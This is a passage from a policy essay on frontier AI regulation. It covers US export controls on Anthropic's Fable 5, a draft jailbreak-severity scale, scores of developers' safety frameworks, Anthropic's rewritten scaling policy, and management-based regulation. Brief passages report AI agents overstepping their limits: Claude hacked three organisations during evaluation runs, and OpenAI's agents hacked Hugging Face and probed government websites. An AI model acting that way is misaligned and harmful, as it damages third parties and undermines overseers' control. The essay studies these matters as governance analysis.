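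The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that his letter cited the company's pledge to address security risks and its agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required". Neither the pledge nor the approval came with a published test that the next developer could prepare for.

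OpenAI soon faced a similar problem. At the government's request, it at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". No public standard specified the conditions for ending the restriction.

#### Comparison with grounding an aircraft

The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 for far longer than the 18 days that the government restricted Fable 5. The grounding was also stricter in a sense, because airlines could not argue that other aircraft had similar faults. But the FAA had named the unsafe condition and already had written requirements for the batteries, so Boeing knew what the FAA was judging, even if it might have disagreed with the judgment.

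The legal basis was also firmer. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that questions whether this rule applies to a model running on American servers, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

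Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. If Fable 5 could help criminals attack a bank, it could help American criminals too. The directive covered everyone only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart.

Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, two days before the directive, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. So the dispute was more about when the government should block a model than about whether it should have the power to do so.

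#### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

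Amazon's technique shows how difficult the scoring may be. On Anthropic's evidence, it would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same. But if it only required asking the model to fix some code, it might score high on the last two. The outcome would depend on how the criteria are combined, which Anthropic has not yet settled. A finished scale would still be an advance, because it could let a developer and a regulator disagree about a particular score instead of about whether the finding matters.

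Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and to share information quickly about serious jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary. The companies that would have to follow the scale are helping to write it, so although it would be external to each firm, it would not be external to the industry.

#### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, first called the directive "baffling", partly because the administration was relaxing controls on selling advanced chips to China. In late June he argued more broadly, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that the June executive order was voluntary in name but had created compulsory licensing in practice. He wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", by which he meant the administration too.

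Ball doubted that officials could soon write a good standard, because few of them had technical experience of frontier AI and part of the order's testing programme was classified. He also thought developers had to release models to perfect their safeguards, because they learn from how the public uses them. He still considered the government's security concerns legitimate and had raised similar ones while working at the White House.

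Dean Ball had an interest in the matter. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI. He was to start as its head of strategic futures on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He wrote that the views in his post were not OpenAI's. His criticism defended the right of Anthropic, a competitor, to sell its model, but OpenAI was under similar restrictions and would also benefit from lifting them.

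Ball predicted that without a standard, the government would refuse every request for a general release. He was wrong, since it cleared Fable 5 within days. His complaint about the missing requirements was better founded, because the government approved the model without publishing any. Without a standard, officials can either approve or refuse a model, and outsiders cannot check whether the decision was justified.

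### Federal legislation since October 2026

Congress has not yet replaced this arrangement with a law. One Republican and one Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a change that would allow stricter state laws.

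The change matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because California and New York currently bind developers more than federal law does. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

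Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to blocking state laws for even three years because AI changes so quickly. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, wanted one national standard because differing state rules are costly for small firms.

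Schruers uses "standard" to mean a uniform set of legal duties, not a technical standard for models. Congress could give every developer the same duties on transparency, audits and incident reports and still let each one decide how dangerous a model it may release.

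## The case that management systems need external standards

The case against letting each developer decide how much risk to accept has four premises. They come from several authors, not all of whom would accept the conclusion.

1. *Risk management needs an acceptable level of risk that the company does not set for itself.* Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should set this level, as the FAA does for aircraft.
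2. *It needs knowledge of how the product can fail.* Campos and colleagues also want developers to work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The further claim that design approval forces companies to acquire such knowledge is an inference from aviation's rules.
3. *An auditor needs a fixed reference to identify a breach.* Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept them.
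4. *Under competition, a standard that a company sets for itself will move.* In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gives competition as its reason for weakening its own commitments.

Both 2025 papers come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, so much of the support for three of the premises comes from one group.

The weak version of the conclusion is that a management system without an external standard cannot assure outsiders that a risk is acceptable. The strong version is that such a system cannot reduce the risk.

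### An acceptable level of risk

Campos and colleagues describe a link between how much risk is tolerable, how capable the model is, and how strong its safeguards are. Any two of these determine the third. Suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 10% chance each year of a serious attack on a power grid, and that this chance falls in proportion to the share of attempts the safeguards stop. The safeguards must then stop 90% of attempts if the tolerable chance is 1%, but only half if it is 5%. A developer whose safeguards stop 70% without a stated tolerance has in effect accepted a 3% chance, but outsiders cannot see that it made this choice.

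The developer also has a reason to set a lenient risk tolerance. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so a developer may be able to meet a strict tolerance only by limiting the model's capabilities, which means giving up part of its own product.

Bengio and colleagues found that developers' frameworks typically lack quantitative risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers they assessed below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Developers often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

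Campos and colleagues contrast this with the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They mistakenly treat it as a limit on all catastrophic accidents combined, equal to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, but it applies to each failure condition separately. The contrast still holds because the manufacturer does not choose the figure.

One could reply that aviation's limits are not fully external either, because regulators negotiated them with the industry. British regulators derived the 10⁻⁹ figure from airlines' existing accident rate. Engineers from aerospace companies helped write DO-178C, and companies comment on the FAA's proposed rules.

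But once the FAA publishes a limit, it applies to every manufacturer, and Boeing cannot relax it halfway through a project because a test went badly. The premise should therefore be more modest: companies may help set the acceptable level of risk, as long as no company can set or change it alone.

A risk tolerance that a developer sets for itself still has some use. Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances until regulators act. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Critics could argue that 10% is too high, but they would have no figure to dispute if the developer only promised to keep risk "acceptable".

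### Knowledge of how a model can fail

An aircraft maker cannot show that its design meets the FAA's limits without studying how each function might fail. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do similar work, using two methods that engineers combine in aviation and nuclear power. Event trees trace the possible consequences of something going wrong, and fault trees trace a failure back to its possible causes. An AI developer could use them to break a cyberattack into steps, then ask experts which task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, ten percentage points.

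Stelling and colleagues found little of this in the frameworks. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of causes. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model breaks into a company's network without human help, even though the software is up to date and users need more than a password to log in. No developer published the probability or severity of its scenarios. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed.

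The main objection is that a management process can produce this knowledge itself. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. In their example, a risk assessment might cover only what a model learned about biology in training, but a model that accepts very long inputs can also pick up dangerous knowledge from documents a user gives it. Testers who notice this can add it to the assessment.

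Internal reviews have also uncovered real failures where no external technical standard applied. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

But it learned this only after the break-ins. Design approval requires the analysis before passengers use the product, and this timing may matter even more for AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which will not work if the first accident is irreversible. They also found that none of the 12 developers had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

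Analysis in advance can still be badly wrong, as it was for the 787's batteries. An authority also cannot demand knowledge that nobody has, such as a reliable failure rate for software. The premise about knowledge is therefore the weakest of the four. Companies can learn how their products fail without an external standard, and approval mainly adds a deadline, because a company cannot sell the product until it has done that work.

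### What an auditor can check

Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company has broken its own rules. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through. California's SB 53 now allows fines when a developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. If auditors can check companies against their published commitments, they may not need an external standard.

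A company can rewrite the commitments it is audited against. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded them. xAI left these thresholds out of the final version, released in August 2025. An auditor using that version would have no threshold to compare with the results.

Vague wording can have a similar effect. Most of the 12 developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise, because a company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept it.

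### The scores of 12 frameworks

In their study, which first appeared in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much developers commit to in their frameworks. They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for example, is whether the developer states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each domain. The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework does not mention it, to 100%, if the framework meets it in full. They weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was, and gave equal weight to four areas:

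| Area | Median | Highest-scoring developer | Best practices of all developers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%, and OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

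The gap is widest in governance, where developers could improve without waiting for a technical standard. The median score for having a dedicated executive for risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit. Aviation authorities have long expected companies with an SMS to name an accountable executive.

These scores measure only written frameworks, so a developer with careful staff and a short framework would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed framework would score well. The researchers also gave credit for having a capability threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores depend on judgment too. The researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

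The researchers did not score an airline or an aircraft maker on the same criteria. Their benchmark is an ideal, and a real aviation company might also fall well short of it.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third with 24%. The criteria come from SaferAI's earlier paper, so a company that took SaferAI's advice would tend to score better whether or not its models were safer.

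The study is more convincing about the wording of the frameworks than about the ranking of the developers. The researchers published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether a commitment is as vague as claimed.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

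Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

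Two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, compared the old and new policies. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main changes were:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | No commitment to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
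| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic must argue that the risk is acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A strong argument for safety is only a recommendation, and the threshold is higher |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

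The rewrite is good evidence that a voluntary standard can change, because Anthropic names competition as the cause. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its old promise already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next year, Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

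Anthropic made the change partly because of competition and partly because it had come to see specifying safeguards for much more capable models in advance as "overly rigid." A regulator that wrote its standard too early might have to revise it for the same reason, but it would normally do so in public and for every company at once.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to add costly safeguards or even pause. A company can still classify a system leniently under an external standard, as Boeing did with MCAS. But Boeing could not change the FAA's definitions, and outside experts could later compare its classification with them.

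The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. An auditor has to establish which version applied on which day, although frequent revision does not necessarily mean weaker commitments.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, developers held back training and releases although no law required them to. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

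In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced a further delay on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes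 next AI model to January*.

Anthropic's delay is a better counterexample than OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents and so are weaker evidence of what a company does before anything goes wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei also describes how competition might raise voluntary standards. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible for practices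 that outsiders can see.

Assessments of the November delay differ because they measure different things. Amodei, describing what the company gives up, called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) considers the benefit to the public. It uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, with Anthropic's other research continuing in the meantime. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks this one is slightly too low.

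Outsiders also cannot verify the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its preparations are good enough. According to the post, Anthropic had already told investors in October, in a filing made before it sold shares to the public, that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month. This makes the delay more believable, because securities law, rather than Anthropic's safety framework, makes a false statement in that filing legally risky.

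Anthropic's market position may have helped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. A leading company can delay more easily than one that is behind, and Anthropic promises in its new policy to adopt stronger safeguards when it has a clear lead. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

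The premise about competition is therefore too strong if it means that voluntary standards always get weaker. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February but chose to delay a training run in the autumn. Outsiders still find it hard to rely on a voluntary standard that sometimes weakens and sometimes strengthens.

### Assurance and risk reduction

A developer's framework alone cannot assure outsiders that the developer's models are safe enough, because the developer decides what "enough" means, can change its mind, and holds most of the evidence. Letting in independent evaluators only partly solves this. According to Diario TI, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had almost doubled in a year, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned against trusting big technology companies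 to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and he wants Congress to require outside testing.

An auditor with enough access can still confirm narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran a test it promised to run. Such checks are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for a finding that the model is safe.

The stronger claim, that frameworks cannot reduce risk without an external standard, does not follow. A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does so regardless of who decided to install it. Anthropic introduced such classifiers under its own policy and kept them after rewriting that policy. The Lac-Mégantic disaster is weak evidence for the stronger claim, because the railway barely ran its safety management system.

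We don't know how much risk the frameworks remove. Stelling and colleagues assumed that better frameworks go with lower risk, but did not test this. Frameworks could even do some harm by giving false reassurance. Williams and Freund write that many people took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people may have seen less need for a law as a result.

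A framework also covers only the company that adopts it. Six developers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. One company's framework could therefore make its own models safer while total risk from AI continued to rise.

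## The case for regulating management before technical rules exist

Outside standards might make developers' risk management more trustworthy, but someone has to know what they should require. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can know this for most of AI. They want the law to require firms to manage their own risks, under active supervision, without waiting for technical rules.

### Why fixed rules may not fit AI

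One argument for regulating management first is that technical rules suit AI poorly. A regulator writes one rule for many products, so the products need to be fairly similar and to cause known problems for reasons the regulator understands. AI rarely meets these conditions. One system steers a car and another recommends videos, while a general-purpose model may write code for one user and draft a letter for the next. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a rule may soon be out of date.

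The harms also vary. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but it could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring program that had learned to favour men from past applications, most of which came from men. A single design rule or test would probably not have caught both problems.

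A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it is aimed at. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by relying on postcodes. The ban could also stop developers from using racial data to check for such discrimination.

A performance-based rule doesn't dictate the design, but the regulator must define and measure the result. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" He notes that voluntary guidelines mostly use general words such as "fair" and "safe". Campos and colleagues also start from this lack of a precise standard, but conclude that regulators should supply one.

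Firms know more about their own systems than regulators do, so Coglianese and Crum would make firms responsible for finding the risks. A firm would document what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, reduce the risks it finds and keep checking after release. In the Arizona case, they suggest, an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The suggestion benefits from hindsight, but it shows how the method could work without a rule on night-time testing, since the reviewer would only have to notice the gap in the plan.

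They still allow fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems. A regulation could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. A car's braking system should pass the ordinary braking test whether or not it contains AI.

### The conditions for management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* explains how to choose between types of rule. If a regulator can easily measure the harm, it can set a performance standard. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a technology. The case for management duties is strongest when neither condition holds.

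Frontier AI only partly fits the conditions that favor regulating management. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, and these companies build broadly similar models. The case for management duties therefore depends more on how fast the technology changes and how hard it is to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe than on differences between the firms.

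These conditions show only that the alternatives are poor. Management duties also need firms to look for risks that matter to the public, and firms may have a reason not to. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will uncover a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company. Now add a 10% chance that the study uncovers a change that helps only the public, costs the company $2 million, and that the regulator will then order. The expected value becomes:

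0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company would now rather not do the study, even if it were free. A regulator that enforces only the follow-up may therefore get less planning than before, so it also has to require the study and be able to recognise a token one.

AI developers face a similar choice when a worrying test result would oblige them to add costly safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same objection to laws that would apply only once a model shows a dangerous property, since developers could avoid these laws by not looking for that property.

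### What this demands of regulators

Coglianese and Crum would have the regulator decide which systems a management duty should cover, how strict the duty should be, and what auditors may see, including information about a model's training. They would ask more of a developer whose systems have caused trouble before, such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or approval of its plan.

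Regulators know less than the firms they supervise. Management duties reduce this problem because the regulator no longer has to work out every control itself. But it still has to judge the firm's plan, and American meat inspection shows how hard that can be. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant when it began to require food-safety plans in 1996. According to a 2002 government audit that Coglianese and Lazer cite, these inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

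Planning can also become mere paperwork. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line it chose to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the requirement began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the FDA's rules. Coglianese warns in The Regulatory Review that even firms that start out conscientious may slip into routine form-filling.

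More seriously, a firm may omit a hazard from its plan if the hazard would be expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to find it. The firm's own knowledge is most valuable for these hazards. Coglianese and Lazer suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing firms that falsify data, and taking some measurements independently. Private auditors can add capacity, but an auditor the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

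Coglianese and Lazer think having regulators approve plans in advance is most useful where nobody can say beforehand what makes a plan acceptable and where firms may treat planning as a formality. Approval becomes too expensive when there are many sites, and the main American rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000. Frontier AI should be easier to supervise in this respect, since a regulator could assign a permanent team to each of ten developers. By these criteria, frontier AI suits a stricter version of management-based regulation than California's SB 53, which does not require developers to get their frameworks approved.

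The approval would have to be quick. Coglianese and Lazer warned that the USDA's backlog could leave plants either unable to change their old plans or using new ones for years before anyone reviewed them.

### What the food and chemical precedents rest on

Coglianese and Crum cite food safety, chemical facilities and pollution as areas that already have management duties, and they report lower risks in food safety and pollution. In all three areas, firms also had to meet requirements that they did not write:

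| Management duty | Outside requirements alongside it |
|---|---|
| Meat and poultry safety plans | Sanitation rules, inspectors in every plant, limits on bacteria |
| Juice safety plans | A minimum reduction in dangerous microbes |
| Chemical process safety | Recognised engineering practice for equipment |
| Massachusetts plans to use fewer toxic chemicals | Ordinary federal and state pollution limits |

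Since the early twentieth century, federal inspectors had checked meat plants for cleanliness and carcasses by sight and smell. The USDA added the plans because inspectors could not see or smell most bacterial contamination. It also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, but testing alone was not enough, because inspectors could take only a few samples and some meat had to leave the plant before the results arrived. Aviation added safety management in much the same way, to older rules that could not cover every hazard.

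An external standard needs a sound legal basis as well as a measurable quantity. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the USDA had exceeded its powers in setting the *Salmonella* limit, partly because the limit counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant.

The best evidence that food-safety plans work comes from a study, cited by Coglianese and Crum, that found less foodborne illness after the FDA required such plans from juice makers. But the FDA's juice rule also generally requires processors to cut the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000. Processors can choose their method, such as heat or ultraviolet light, but they must meet that target. The fall in illness is therefore evidence for combining plans with a technical target, and doesn't show what plans would have achieved alone.

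Chemical safety is a closer parallel to AI, because accidents are rare, sites differ greatly, and no simple test can show that a site handles its chemicals safely. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote its process safety rule after a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Under the rule, a company must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, and audit its compliance every three years.

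OSHA's rule sets no permitted probability for an explosion, but it requires companies to document that their equipment complies with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice. In effect, this brings in the codes engineers have written for pressure vessels, pipes and relief valves. If a relief valve is too small, an inspector can cite the relevant code.

There has to be an outside reference, but it does not have to be a government limit or an approval before use, as Britain's offshore safety cases also suggest. Engineers had studied burst pressure vessels for generations before OSHA wrote its rule, but nobody has comparable experience of preventing an AI model from helping with a biological weapon.

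A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals comes closest to regulating management alone. Firms that use large amounts of these chemicals must study how to use less and write a plan, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but they do not have to carry it out or publish it. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found lower toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws.

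This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do. However, a firm that uses less of a chemical also spends less on it. An AI developer has a similar financial reason to stop its model from deleting customers' files, but a much weaker one to pay for protection against a rare attack on strangers.

The precedents therefore give little reason to expect AI duties to work as well as those for food or pollution did. But they don't show that lawmakers should wait for technical standards, because a developer with no duty to look for hazards won't necessarily find more of them while regulators work on those standards.

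### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a joint paper, Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law should apply to companies, for example to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House and about a year before he criticised the withdrawal of Fable 5.

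Most earlier proposals applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing on each answer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing used in failed training runs or in generating training data.

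Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. Suppose a developer has a highly capable AI agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A regulator that examined each separately might approve both, although together they could be dangerous. A developer could also let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

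They compare AI with banking and argue that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". A medicine rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps updating it and defending it against new attacks.

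Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties that resemble an SMS more than a type certificate, because the duties apply to an organisation and continue for as long as it operates. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and again whenever they make a decision likely to add a major capability or risk, much as an airline has to reassess its risks when its operations change. A developer might also need a chief risk officer who reports to the board, similar to an airline's accountable executive.

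A type certificate covers one design, so somebody has to decide when a change makes it a new design. Aviation has procedures for this, though the 737 MAX showed how badly they can work. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the decision to be harder for AI, because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. If the whole company reports regularly instead, nobody has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

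But an airline's SMS covers aircraft whose designs an authority has already approved. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain whom the law should cover but leave open how safe a developer must be. They list possible duties, from public disclosure to supervision as intensive as nuclear power's, without choosing between them. A law that applied to companies could still include an external standard for their models.

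They also consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up to stay below the spending threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and few firms are large enough to try. They have no good answer to the second, which concerns smaller developers. If dangerous capabilities spread, a company well behind the frontier could release a model that helps someone build a weapon. This is a disadvantage of regulating only the largest companies, and aviation's design approval doesn't share it because it applies to small aircraft makers too.

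### Early rules and frequent revision

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that developers should build risk management the way they build products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He calls early if-then commitments a sort of minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can usefully try.

He gives two reasons for not waiting. Mature risk management took decades to develop in other industries, and some of the evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do. To assess whether AI could help with a chemical weapon, for example, a developer needs to know which steps a model could assist with, for which kinds of attacker, and how well its safeguards would hold. The developer cannot fully measure these things before the model exists.

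Karnofsky has an interest in the companies' approach. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic.

His comparison with products is weaker for safeguards against rare catastrophes. A company learns quickly from a bad product because users complain or leave, and safeguards against ordinary misuse can improve in the same way because people try to break them every day. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may look successful for years simply because nobody has seriously tested it. To improve it, developers have to create their own evidence through simulated attacks and outside testing.

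Frequent revision can also weaken a framework. Karnofsky suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks, and partly by whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Anthropic revises its framework often, but one revision removed its promise to pause. Whether a company resolves its open questions is the better measure, because dropping a commitment doesn't resolve the question behind it.

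Karnofsky accepts that governments cannot revise rules as easily as companies can. Each change to a law can start a new political fight, so an early rule may freeze poor practice. He suggests three ways round this:

- require companies to publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to them;
- fund expert government bodies but limit their powers at first, for example to publishing reports;
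- guide the courts on lawsuits over actual or imminent harm, and let judges weigh the details of each case.

SB 53 largely follows the first of these. It lets developers rewrite their frameworks as they learn, which avoids freezing early practice but also lets them weaken their safeguards. A law could instead let developers improve their methods freely but require a regulator's consent before they reduce protection. The regulator would need enough expertise to tell improvements from reductions.

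### From principles to specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett and colleagues, proposes that regulators start with general principles and move towards specific rules over time. For example, a principle might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and a later rule would specify which tests to run and how to run them.

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ways to report vulnerabilities. Considering each practice separately lets regulators write some rules before others. For example, a regulator might be able to set a deadline for responding to vulnerability reports long before it could say which test result makes a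 model too dangerous to release.

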